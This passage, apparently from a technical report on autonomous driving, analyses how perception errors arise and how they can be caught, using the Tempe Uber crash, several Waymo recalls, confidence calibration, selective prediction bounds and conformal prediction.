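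People can also alter the scene deliberately. Researchers have misled both sign recognition and object detection this way, and Willers and colleagues note that an attacker can do it without hacking into the car. Commercial systems seem harder to mislead than research models. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) found attacks that worked every time against certain commercial functions, but the overall success rate was much lower than expected. One possible reason is that many commercial systems store signs they have already recognised, which should make a real sign harder to hide but could also preserve a false one. Although ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, Abrecht and colleagues treat an altered scene as a possible trigger because it exploits a weakness the network already has.

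Hardware faults can corrupt a network's calculations without crashing the computer, which engineers call silent data corruption. A flipped bit in a stored weight, for example, could make a detector miss a cyclist in plain view. Schotschneider and colleagues describe a monitor by Geissler and colleagues that looks for this corruption in the pattern of values inside the network. Another possible check runs the same frame through a second, intact computer and compares the results. That would not help with the van, the scooter or the glare, because both computers would produce the same wrong answer.

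Errors can also develop over several frames that each look acceptable alone. In another of Yang and Wang's simulations, a mailbox hid up to 40 percent of a pedestrian, and the detector's confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames before it recovered. A score of 0.6 is far above Autoware's cut-off of 0.2 for its camera detector. But a tracker needs steady detections to estimate speed and direction. If they flicker or the label keeps changing, the forecast can be wrong even when every frame contains the object.

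### Missed objects

Any of these causes can make a detector miss an object. Misses are especially hard to check because a detector scores only the objects it detects.

One recall may involve missed objects. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, Waymo reported that its cars had collided with chains, gates and similar barriers. Waymo gave no cause in the filing. The cars may have failed to detect the barriers, since a chain across a driveway is thin and easy to miss, or they may have detected them and misjudged the way through.

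A check for missed objects has to treat empty space as a prediction, such as "the lane is clear for the next 50 metres", which data from a second sensor can contradict. A monitor can also check the network's internal activity for signs of missed objects. Schotschneider and colleagues describe one by Yatbaz and colleagues that does this for a lidar detector. It worked better using the network's earlier layers than using only the last one.

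Yang and Wang's monitor checks that the detector keeps reporting a nearby pedestrian with high confidence in at least 90 percent of frames, so it raised an alarm when the tracked pedestrian vanished in the glare. Across 100 difficult simulated scenarios, the detector broke this requirement in 31, and the monitor caught 29 of them. It missed the other two because the detector confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and the requirement applied only to objects labelled as pedestrians.

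Yang and Wang propose an additional rule that the model must never label a real pedestrian a "statue". Their version uses the ground truth, so it works only in a simulator. On the road, the car would need other evidence that the supposed statue is a person, such as seeing it walk.

### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car fitted with Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. One human operator was at the wheel. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and continued to track her, but never labelled her a pedestrian.

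| Seconds before impact | Label | Tracking history used for the forecast | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None: first detection | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | None: treated as a new object | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | None: label changed | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Available again | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other several times | Lost at each change | Switches between static and along the left lane |
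| 2.6 | Bicycle | None: label changed | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Available again | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | None: label changed | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | None: label changed | In the car's lane |

The label changes did so much damage because Uber's software forecast an object's path from its earlier positions and a presumed goal, and a new label could affect both. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. It normally assumed that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, for instance, but it gave objects labelled "other" no goal and treated them as static. It therefore handled a woman walking across the road as a series of new objects, each either standing still or travelling along the next lane.

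A single correct label might not have been enough either. The software did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. According to the NTSB, it might have used her measured movement to predict that she would cross, but only if it had continually labelled her a pedestrian.

At 1.5 seconds, with the woman partly in the car's lane, the system planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds there was no longer room, and the system first detected an emergency. The car was travelling at 43 mph.

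The system still did not brake hard. Uber's engineers were worried about false alarms, so they had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking to let the system verify the hazard or the operator take over. When the delay ended, the system could not avoid the collision within its braking limits, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was traveling at 39 mph. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's distraction by her phone and that Uber's inadequate safety culture had contributed.

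### When a check could have acted

Rejecting a prediction would have been most useful while the car could still stop in time. Uber's software limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. Within those limits, a car travelling at about 45 mph needs roughly 42 metres to stop, ignoring any delay in the brakes. The car was 42 metres from the point of impact about 2.2 seconds before the collision.

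The earliest warning sign came at 5.2 seconds, when the system replaced the radar's label for the object, "vehicle", with the lidar's label, "other". A check that compared sensors could have flagged this, but the evidence was weak because "other" meant only that the system had not identified the object.

The forecasts were better evidence. From 5.2 to 4.2 seconds before impact, the system treated the woman as static. At an ordinary walking pace she would have moved about 1.4 metres in that time, so a check that compared the forecast with her next measured positions could have rejected the forecast with about four seconds left. The check would have needed its own record of her positions, one that stayed intact when the system changed her label.

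Between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds, the label switched back and forth several times. Real objects don't change type like this, and a check for consistent labels could have rejected the sequence at least half a second before the deadline for a full stop. A check that examined each label by itself would have had much less evidence of an error, because vehicles and bicycles are common in traffic lanes and "bicycle" was partly right. The NTSB's timeline gives no confidence scores, so it does not show whether a confidence threshold would have helped.

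This is easier to see in hindsight. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. If the system's labels for bushes, signs or parked cars often changed on those trips, a consistency check would have repeatedly stopped the cars for no reason. The check would also have had to be able to trigger braking, and Uber's engineers had already chosen to delay braking because they distrusted the system's alarms.

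An independent system could still have helped after the 2.2-second deadline. The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which was inactive whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement and found that the car's brakes would have activated 1.4 seconds before impact. The car slowed enough for her to get out of the way in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse.

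After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when its label changes, allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and brake without the one-second delay. In Uber's own simulation, a later version identified the woman 4.5 seconds before impact and avoided the crash. That version combined several changes, so the result does not show which mattered most.

### A correct prediction and a wrong plan

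During the last 1.2 seconds in Tempe, the forecast correctly placed the woman in the car's path, which mattered most. Her label was still wrong, but a correct one would not have removed the one-second delay. That delay came from a bad rule for responding to predictions, which a check on the predictions can't catch.

One way to tell a prediction failure from a planning failure is to imagine replacing the system's prediction with the ground truth. If the car would then have acted safely, the prediction was at fault; if not, the plan was. Both can be at fault in the same crash, as they were in Tempe. The school-bus recall also involved both a changed forecast and a rule for giving way.

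Applying this test requires knowing what the car predicted, and recall filings often don't include enough detail to determine that. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio. The water washed it into Salado Creek, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026), and nobody was hurt. In its filing for recall 26E026, which covers 3,791 vehicles, Waymo told NHTSA that the car had detected "potentially untraversable flood water" and continued at reduced speed.

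The filing establishes that the car detected water, slowed and did not stop, but Waymo left the field for the cause blank. The car may have underestimated the depth, in which case a check on that prediction could have helped. Or it may have assessed the danger correctly and followed a rule that required it only to slow down. The recall concerns higher-speed roads, but this is weak evidence that the rule differed by type of road, because a faster car also has less time to assess the water ahead.

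As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather restrictions and map changes to keep its cars away from places with a higher risk of flooding. This should help whether the fault was in the prediction or the plan, so it does not show which was at fault. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), the agency's letter acknowledging the recall, describes the behaviour but does not give a cause.

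NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), on closed freeway construction zones, gives more detail about a group of six incidents in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April. Waymo's cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into construction zones, so a check on predictions would at least have had an error to catch. Waymo does not explain whether the cars failed to detect the signs or detected but misread them.

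The cause of the San Francisco Bay Area incidents is less clear. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo attributes this to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. A check on a car's recognition of the zone would have correctly accepted the prediction if the car had recognised the zone and entered it to avoid something else, but should have rejected the prediction if the car had not recognised the zone. Waymo's wording allows either case, and the field for the cause is blank here too.

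Waymo's first version of the report, filed on 17 June, promised software improvements but didn't describe them in detail. The version of 2 July lists better recognition of construction zones, a higher priority for them over other hazards, and lower speeds when the car detects that it may be in one. These changes address both explanations, so they don't show which fault caused the Bay Area incidents. Slowing down is sensible when the car is unsure whether it is in a construction zone, but it isn't always enough, since the car in San Antonio also slowed down.

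The boundary also depends on how the car is built. In a modular pipeline with a rule-based planner, a bad rule is separate from the predictions it uses. In an end-to-end model, the trajectory is itself a prediction, so a check can reject a path into a flooded lane even if the model has correctly detected the water. But someone has to decide what counts as a safe path, and if the engineers wrongly believe that slowing down is enough, they may build the same mistake into the check.

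## Confidence scores and refusing to answer

The check that needs the least extra computation uses the confidence score that most classifiers and detectors already attach to each output. A car can be programmed not to act on an output when its score is low. This catches many ordinary errors, such as misclassifying a half-hidden pedestrian. It misses wrong outputs that have high scores, so researchers have proposed many other scores to catch them.

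### How a classifier arrives at 95 percent

The last layer of a classifier produces one number for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. With K classes and logits z₁ to z_K, the probability of class k is

p_k = exp(z_k) / ( exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K) ).

The network predicts the class with the largest logit, and the probability of that class is the usual confidence score. If the logits are 6 for "pole", 3 for "pedestrian" and 1 for "cyclist", the network predicts "pole" with a probability of 95 percent and assigns 5 percent to "pedestrian".

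The probabilities depend only on the differences between the logits. Logits of 1, −2 and −4 also give 95 percent for "pole", although the evidence for every class is weaker. The probabilities must add up to 100 percent, so an object that belongs to none of the three classes can still get a high score for one of them.

Training tends to push the scores up further. The usual training loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class, and it keeps falling as p approaches 1. Even after the network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can still reduce the loss by spreading the logits further apart. Doubling the three logits above raises the score from 95 to 99.7 percent without changing the answer. On new images the network makes more mistakes than it did in training, but its logits are still far apart.

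Guo and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2017 with *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They found that modern networks' confidence scores often do not match their actual accuracy, according to *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026). But Minderer and colleagues found that some newer, non-convolutional networks were well calibrated, according to *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024).

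### Why better calibration may not help

A score is calibrated if 90 percent of the predictions with a score of 90 percent are correct. Engineers usually measure this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort n test predictions into M bins by confidence, then compare the accuracy in each bin with its average confidence:

ECE = Σ (|B_m| / n) · | acc(B_m) − conf(B_m) |, summed over the bins B₁ to B_M.

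A detector can have a low ECE even if its scores don't separate correct predictions from errors. For example, a detector that is right on 98 percent of frames and gives every frame a score of 98 percent has an ECE of zero, but its scores can't be used to choose which frames to reject.

Temperature scaling, a simple and common way to repair calibration, divides every logit by a positive number T before applying softmax:

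p_k = exp(z_k / T) / ( exp(z₁ / T) + … + exp(z_K / T) ).

Engineers choose T using data that the network did not train on. A value above 1 lowers the confidence scores, and the predicted class never changes. With two classes, let m be the margin by which the predicted class's logit exceeds the other. The formula then reduces to

p = 1 / ( 1 + exp(−m / T) ).

For any T, a larger margin gives a larger p, so the predictions stay in the same order. Suppose a wrong prediction has a margin of 4 and a correct one has a margin of 2. With T = 1 their scores are 98 and 88 percent, and with T = 2 they are 88 and 73 percent. The wrong prediction still ranks higher, so any threshold that rejects it also rejects the correct one.

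Temperature scaling is guaranteed to preserve the ranking of predictions by confidence only when there are two classes, though *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) repeats the common claim that it leaves the ranking unchanged. With eleven classes, for example, suppose prediction A has one rival class whose logit is 2 below the winner's and nine that are very far below, while prediction B has all ten rivals 5 below. At temperature T = 1, A scores 88 percent and B scores 94 percent. At T = 2, the ranking reverses, with A at 73 percent and B at 55 percent.

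Temperature scaling seems to have little effect on the ranking of real networks' predictions by confidence. Researchers often measure the quality of such a ranking by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUROC is 50 percent for a useless score and 100 percent for a perfect one. For one network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, Zhu and colleagues report an AUROC of 93.2 percent before temperature scaling and 92.3 percent after it. Even when they chose the temperature T on the test data, which a real system could not do, the AUROC rose only to 93.5 percent.

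Calibration is still useful for choosing a threshold, because Chow's rule works only if predictions scored at 99.9 percent are wrong one time in a thousand.

### The error rate among accepted predictions

Selective prediction is a reject option based on a confidence score: the model answers only when its score g(x) is at least as high as a threshold τ. Raising τ lowers the acceptance rate and, if the score is a good one, also the selective risk, which is the error rate among accepted predictions:

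selective risk = (wrong predictions accepted) / (all predictions accepted).

The detector in the earlier example gets 20 of 1,000 predictions wrong. If rejecting the 100 predictions with the lowest scores removes 15 of those errors, the selective risk is 5 in 900, or 0.56 percent. At ten frames a second, the check would reject one frame a second on average, and 85 percent of the rejected predictions would have been correct.

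The five remaining errors are the confident mistakes, and a higher threshold may do little about them. The table continues the invented example.

| Acceptance rate | Errors accepted | Error rate among accepted predictions | Accepted errors as a share of all predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 2.00% | 2.0% |
| 90% | 5 | 0.56% | 0.5% |
| 80% | 4 | 0.50% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 4 | 0.80% | 0.4% |

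Plotting the third column against the first gives the risk-acceptance curve. With a perfect ranking, the curve would reach zero at an acceptance rate of 98 percent, because the 20 errors would have the 20 lowest scores. With a random ranking, it would stay near 2 percent throughout. Here it falls steeply and then rises, because going from 80 to 50 percent acceptance discards 300 correct predictions and no errors. (A measured rate such as 0.56 percent describes only the test sample, although statisticians can use held-out data to derive a bound for new inputs of the same kind.)

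### Scores that need more computation

One way to look for confident mistakes is to test how easily the answer changes. During training, dropout switches off random neurons at each step. Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016, keeps doing this after training. The system passes the same frame through the network many times, with different neurons switched off each time, and averages the class probabilities. If the answer "pole" depends on a few neurons, some passes will give another answer and the average probability of "pole" will fall.

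Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, used 50 passes with dropout for each prediction. At ten frames a second, that is 500 passes a second, which leaves 2 milliseconds for each pass if they run in sequence. Using dropout only in the last layers reduces the computation, since the earlier layers then need to run only once per prediction.

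A deep ensemble averages the outputs of several complete networks, each trained from a different random starting point and with the training data in a different order. *Failure Detection for Motion Prediction of Autonomous Driving* (Shao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses five networks, which require about five times the computation and memory of one.

Several outputs also make it possible to measure disagreement. Entropy measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread, and Shao and colleagues compute it in two ways:

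- total entropy = the entropy of the averaged probabilities;
- data entropy = the average of each network's own entropy.

Mutual information measures how much the networks in an ensemble disagree. It is the total entropy, meaning the entropy of their averaged forecast, minus the average entropy of their individual forecasts. Suppose two networks forecast whether a cyclist will turn. If both give 50 percent, the total entropy is 1 bit and the mutual information is 0, which suggests that the scene is ambiguous. If one is certain that she will turn and the other is certain that she won't, the total entropy and the mutual information are both 1 bit. This suggests that the training data did not settle the question, in which case more data could in theory help. In tests with dropout, however, Jaeger and colleagues did not find that mutual information had the expected advantage on data unlike the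 training set.

Another approach is to train a second network to recognise the first one's errors. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Corbière, 2022) starts from the true class probability, the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class. In the pole example, if the object is really a pedestrian, the highest class probability is 95 percent but the true class probability is 5 percent. Whenever the true class probability is above one half, the classifier is right, because no other class can have a higher probability.

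Nobody knows the true class while driving, so Corbière trains an auxiliary network, ConfidNet, on examples with known answers to estimate the probability that the classifier assigns to the true class. On the road, ConfidNet adds the computation of a small network to the classifier's normal pass, or closer to that of a second pass if it has its own copy of the classifier's early layers. Finding enough errors to learn from is difficult because, as Zhu and colleagues point out, a modern classifier may make few or no mistakes on its training set.

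### A score from explanation heatmaps

In *When Can We Trust Deep Neural Networks?*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) derive a score from heatmaps that show which parts of an image influenced the output. Their network classifies images of the surfaces of electrical components as "defect" or "no defect". They use the score to check only the "no defect" outputs, since a missed defect is the dangerous error.

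The system first uses a method called Grad-CAM to make one heatmap for each possible answer. It then makes a third with FullGrad, which tends to mark anything that isn't plain background, whatever the class. After reducing each heatmap to marked and unmarked areas, it measures how much two maps overlap by their intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the area they cover together. The score is

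ΔIoU = IoU("defect" map, FullGrad map) − IoU("no defect" map, FullGrad map).

If the network misses a scratch, both the FullGrad map and the "defect" map should mark it, so the first overlap is large. The system flags the answer if ΔIoU exceeds 0.2.

The larger of the two test sets had 894 good surfaces and 110 defective ones. The network correctly passed 887 of the good surfaces and missed 19 defects. Rejecting "no defect" answers with confidence below 95 percent caught 2 of the 19 missed defects and raised 13 false alarms. Using the heatmap score instead caught 10 of the 19 and raised 64 false alarms.

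Dong and colleagues' comparison doesn't establish their conclusion that confidence is a poor guide to errors. The heatmap score flagged 74 answers and the confidence threshold flagged only 15, but in both cases about 13 percent of the flagged answers were wrong. A fair test would raise the confidence threshold until it also flagged 74 answers, then count how many of those were wrong.

Altering each image slightly towards "defect" before making the heatmaps can catch more defects. This caught 17 of the 19 misses but flagged 468 of the 887 good surfaces. With a second network, it caught all 14 misses but flagged 631 of the 881 good surfaces. A factory may be able to reinspect 72 percent of its good parts, but a car can't slow down for 72 percent of clear frames. Streets are also full of objects that aren't background, so the FullGrad map would probably be less informative there.

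| Score | Extra work for each prediction | Extra work in development |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | Almost none | None |
| The same with temperature scaling | Almost none | Choosing T on held-out data |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Up to 49 more passes in the tests above | Training with dropout |
| Ensemble of five | Four more passes, four more networks in memory | Training four more networks |
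| Auxiliary network | A small network, up to about one more pass | Training it on examples of errors |
| Heatmap comparison | Backward passes through the network, and more of them if the image is altered first | Choosing a threshold |

Dong and colleagues don't report a running time. A backward pass, which traces an output back through the layers, typically takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass.

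### Benchmarks against the plain softmax score

It would be reasonable to expect the more expensive scores to catch more errors. Jaeger and colleagues tested this by comparing scores from several separate research fields on the same image sets. Their main measure was the area under the risk-acceptance curve (AURC), which is the error rate among accepted predictions averaged over all acceptance rates. Lower is better. These are some of their results for a conventional convolutional network:

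| Score | Wildlife photographs | Tissue slides, familiar hospitals | Tissue slides, new hospital | Photographs in 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 6.2% | 1.0% | 14.3% | 7.0% |
| The same, averaged over dropout passes | 5.3% | 0.7% | 15.1% | 6.7% |
| ConfidNet | 14.3% | 0.5% | 13.2% | 7.3% |

ConfidNet was the best of the three on tissue slides and by far the worst on wildlife. Dropout helped on familiar images but not on slides from the new hospital. With a vision transformer, a different type of network, dropout raised the average error on those slides from 6 to 30 percent. Jaeger and colleagues concluded that no method from the literature beat the softmax scores across a realistic range of failures. They count the dropout average as a softmax score, so the result does not show that a single pass through the network is always enough.

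Their benchmark also explains a disagreement about ConfidNet. ConfidNet had a better AUROC than dropout on two standard sets of photographs, as its inventors had reported. But training with dropout also made the classifier more accurate, so the whole system made fewer errors and left fewer of them undetected. AUROC alone doesn't show this advantage because it only measures how well the confidence scores rank correct predictions above errors.

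Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding can erase differences between confidence scores. Computers store probabilities with limited precision, so many of a very confident network's probabilities round to exactly 1 and can no longer be ranked. For a vision transformer on the ten-class photographs, the AUROC was 94.9 percent with 64-bit numbers, 85.9 percent with the usual 32 bits and 69.3 percent with 16. Engineers who use low-precision arithmetic to save time in a car could make the score much less useful. Jaeger and colleagues recommend higher precision, or temperature scaling before softmax.

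Zhu and colleagues tested methods meant to make confidence more reliable and found that many made errors harder to detect. Label smoothing, for example, improves calibration by training the network towards a probability somewhat below 100 percent for the correct class. On the ten-class photographs, it lowered one network's AUROC from 90.1 to 81.4 percent. Label smoothing reduces confidence on clear images as well as doubtful ones, so the confidence scores of correct and wrong answers end up closer together. Another training method, focal loss, reduced the calibration error on the 100-class photographs from 15.0 to 5.7 percent but barely changed the AUROC, which went from 84.9 to 84.6 percent.

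Scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs often did even worse. One of them, ODIN, had an AUROC of 79.5 percent on the ten-class set. Ordinary errors tend to lie between two known classes, whereas unfamiliar inputs can lie far from all of them, so a score that is good at finding one kind can be bad at finding the other. Zhu and colleagues saw the same pattern on ImageNet, a much larger set with 1,000 classes. They also propose a training method that beat the plain softmax score in their tests.

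*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) showed that the AURC is itself a questionable measure. At very low acceptance rates, one confident mistake makes up a large share of the accepted predictions. Among 1,000 predictions, an error with the highest score adds about eleven times as much to the area as an error in the middle of the ranking, yet the two do the same harm at any fixed threshold that accepts both. Traub and colleagues therefore average accepted errors as a share of all predictions, the last column of the earlier table. In this average, the top error counts only about twice as much as the middle one.

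This changed the top three of the thirteen methods on five of the six datasets. In one comparison, the old measure had given a better score to a method with lower accuracy and a worse ranking, because the other method made a few very confident errors. The images behind those errors were ambiguous or had wrong labels, so some confident errors in a test may be errors in the ground truth.

Jaeger also co-wrote the later paper, so it partly corrects his own group's work. It casts more doubt on the earlier benchmark's detailed rankings than on its warning about new methods, which Zhu and colleagues' AUROC results support independently. A car runs at one threshold, probably with a high acceptance rate, so its engineers should care most about the high-acceptance end of the curve. Traub and colleagues suggest measuring only the relevant part of the curve when an application rules out the rest.

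Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports the plain score as a baseline. *ViLU* (2025) tested CLIP, a large model that matches images with text, on 13 datasets. A simple score beat some more complex methods, but failure predictors trained on data, including the paper's own, beat the simple score. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) reports that scores based on distances inside the network are worse than softmax at finding errors, but that combining them with softmax improves on softmax alone. The gain is largest where the softmax score is weak and small where it is already good. Both papers promote new methods, and the history of ConfidNet is a reason to wait for independent tests.

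A confidence score also has to measure confidence in the output being checked. *Reference-Induced Consensus for Selective Posed-Reference Visual Localization* (2026) studied systems that find a camera's position by first retrieving similar reference images. Confidence in the retrieval predicted position errors barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 52 to 55 percent. Scores that compared several estimates of the position did better on every test set.

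### Predicting the failures of driving models

Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, trained a failure predictor for an end-to-end model that turned camera video into steering and speed. They divided about 150,000 video sequences from Swiss roads into three equal parts. They trained the driving model on the first part, trained the failure predictor on the driving model's errors on the second, and tested both on the third. A model makes few errors on its own training data, so using a separate part gave the predictor more errors to learn from, but it meant that a third of the recordings could not be used to train the driving model.

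The predictor looked at four video frames and the car's recent speed and steering, then classified the next two seconds as safe or hazardous. "Hazardous" meant that the driving model would at some point differ from the human driver by more than a set limit. With the loosest limits (10 degrees of steering-wheel angle or 5 km/h), handing the riskiest 25 percent of driving to a human gave a "safety gain" of 154 percent compared with handing over the same amount at regular intervals. With the strictest limits (5 degrees or 2 km/h), the gain was 19 percent. The predictor also did better than a dropout score, which is evidence that learning from real failures helps.

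But a "failure" here meant that the driving model differed from the human driver, not that the car crashed. A model that slowed for a pedestrian earlier than the human did would also count as failing. The model often "failed" at intersections because it did not know the planned route and so could not know which way the driver would turn. A predictor of these failures could therefore do well partly by recognising intersections.

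Shao and colleagues trained one of their models to predict whether a road user would next go straight, turn left, turn right or stop, using recordings of a single intersection in China. On new data from that intersection, the highest class probability of the five-network ensemble had an AUROC of 91.8 percent for detecting errors, compared with 86 to 87 percent for the individual networks. The ensemble's AUROC was 91.2 percent at an intersection in Bulgaria but fell to 79.3 percent at one in the United States, where the model was also less accurate.

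Forecast paths have no class probability, so Shao and colleagues measured how widely the predicted paths spread out. They rated this measure on a scale where 0 means it is no better than rejecting forecasts at random and 1 means it rejects the worst forecasts first. With the forecasting model Trajectron++, the spread scored 0.73 for one network and 0.78 for five. With PGP, one of the most accurate models of its time, it scored 0.24 and 0.27. PGP groups its sampled paths into clusters before output, which may remove much of the link between spread and error. An engineer who replaced Trajectron++ with PGP and kept the same check could lose most of its benefit.

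### Detected objects and empty road

The usual practice of discarding a detector's low-scoring boxes is dangerous because it can hide a pedestrian from the planner. If the detector drops a pedestrian with a score of 0.15, the planner receives the same list of objects as if she were not there. When a classifier declines to answer, by contrast, the car can register the missing answer and slow down. For a detector's uncertainty to be useful in the same way, the system would have to pass low-scoring boxes to the planner marked as uncertain, and accept more false alarms.

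A missed object has no score, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out, but an ensemble can help if at least one member detects it. *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) groups matching boxes from several detectors and averages their scores, counting a missing box as a score of zero. If one detector of five gives a pedestrian 0.9 and the others miss her, the average is 0.18, just below the cut-off of 0.2 that Autoware uses for its camera detector. Using the highest score instead would keep the pedestrian, but also every false detection by any of the five.

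The planner needs a probability that the road ahead is clear, and box scores don't provide it. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) shows why this probability is hard to derive. Multiplying the probabilities that each pixel is empty gives badly wrong results, because objects cover many neighbouring pixels and the pixels are therefore not independent. For example, if each pixel in a region of 1,000 has a 0.1 percent chance of belonging to an object, multiplication gives the region only a 37 percent chance of being empty. Correcting the probabilities for regions of one size reduced the calibration error from 0.99 to 0.002. For other sizes the error was about as large as before, which is a problem because the area that a car needs to be clear changes with its speed.

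A learned confidence score does not clearly improve on the detector's own. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) compared the two for finding wrong labels in test sets, which is related to checking predictions during driving but not the same task. MetaDetect, which estimates whether each detection is correct, did not consistently do as well as ranking detections by raw confidence.

Bad weather makes the choice of cut-off harder. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews two studies of detectors on data that differ from their training images. Oksuz and colleagues tested a detector trained on one set of driving images on another set, and most of its errors were missed objects. Kuzucu and colleagues found that recalibration improved a detector's scores in fog, but the detector still located objects less accurately. Both groups chose their cut-offs once, on images like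 the training data, and neither could guarantee a miss rate in the new conditions. An operator that set its cut-off on clear days would therefore have to measure how many pedestrians its cars miss in fog, even if the scores for detected pedestrians are well calibrated.

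## Error-rate guarantees from held-out data

The error rate of 0.56 percent among accepted dusk frames describes only the frames in the test. Two statistical methods can turn such a measurement into a guarantee about future predictions. One puts an upper bound on the error rate among predictions above a confidence threshold. The other, conformal prediction, replaces the model's single answer with a set of answers that contains the ground truth at a chosen rate. Both need labelled examples that the model did not train on, and both depend on inputs from the road continuing to resemble those examples.

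### A threshold with a bound on its errors

Suppose that an engineer fixes a threshold in advance, that n held-out predictions pass it, and that e of them are wrong. The upper bound on the selective risk is the value b that solves

Σ C(n, j) · b^j · (1 − b)^(n − j) = δ, summed over j from 0 to e,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n. The left side is the probability of seeing at most e errors if the true rate is b. If the true rate were above b, a result this good would have a probability below δ. (With e = 0, this is the calculation behind the rule of three.) In the invented dusk example, 5 of 900 accepted predictions were wrong, and δ = 5 percent gives a bound of about 1.2 percent, twice the measured rate.

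Engineers try many thresholds and keep the best one, which may have done well on the held-out data only by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a procedure that accounts for this. The engineer supplies a trained classifier, a confidence score, m labelled cases, a target error rate and a permitted failure probability δ. The procedure sorts the cases by score and starts with a threshold in the middle. If the bound there is below the target, it lowers the threshold to accept more predictions, and otherwise it raises it. Each step halves the remaining range, so the search takes at most k steps, where k is log₂ m rounded up. Each step uses δ/k in place of δ, so the failure probabilities add up to at most δ. For 1,000 dusk frames, k is 10, and the bound for 5 errors in 900 rises from 1.2 to 1.6 percent.

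The procedure assumes that the labelled cases and all future inputs are independent draws from the same distribution. It assumes nothing about the confidence score, so the bound is valid even when the score is poor, though it may then stay far above the target.

With a target error rate of 1 percent and δ = 0.001, Geifman and El-Yaniv's classifier accepted 78.6 percent of new images from the ten-class photographs and got 0.92 percent of those wrong. On the 100-class photographs, it accepted 21 percent at a 2 percent target. On ImageNet, their better network accepted 59 percent at a 2 percent target when an answer counted as correct if the right class was among its first five guesses, and 26 percent when only the first guess counted.

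The published bounds look too tight, however. For the 1 percent target, the procedure accepted predictions on about 3,911 of roughly 5,000 held-out images, and about 31 of those predictions were wrong. The paper gives a bound of 0.99 percent, but solving the equation with δ = 0.001 and 13 steps gives about 1.5 percent. To certify 1 percent at that acceptance rate, the procedure could have allowed only about 17 errors. The error rate on new images stayed below 1 percent, but the stated confidence of 99.9 percent does not follow from these counts.

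*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), which concerns checks on mathematical answers, describes a simpler way to avoid the luck problem. The engineer chooses the threshold on one labelled set and computes the bound on another. Because the second set tests only one threshold, the engineer doesn't need to divide δ, and the dusk bound returns to 1.2 percent, though this method requires more labelled data. Neither approach guarantees the acceptance rate, so a check could stay within its error target and still reject far more predictions than its engineers planned. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) aims to close this gap.

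### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction keeps every input and makes the answer less specific when the model is unsure. Its most common version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Set aside n labelled cases that the model did not train on, known as the calibration set.
2. Give each case a nonconformity score, which is high when the true answer fits the model's output badly. For a classifier, this can be one minus the probability that the model gave to the true class.
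3. Choose a permitted miss rate α and find q, the k-th smallest score, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉.
4. For a new input, output every answer whose score is no higher than q.

With n = 999 and α = 0.01, k is 1,000 × 0.99 = 990, so q is the 990th smallest score. The new case, whose true answer is still unknown, brings the total to 1,000 scores. If it is of the same kind as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. In the lowest 990 places, its score is no higher than q, so the set contains the true answer. The coverage, which is the probability that the set contains the true answer, is therefore at least 99 percent.

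This argument doesn't depend on how good the model is. A worse model has higher scores on the calibration set, which raises q and makes the prediction sets larger.

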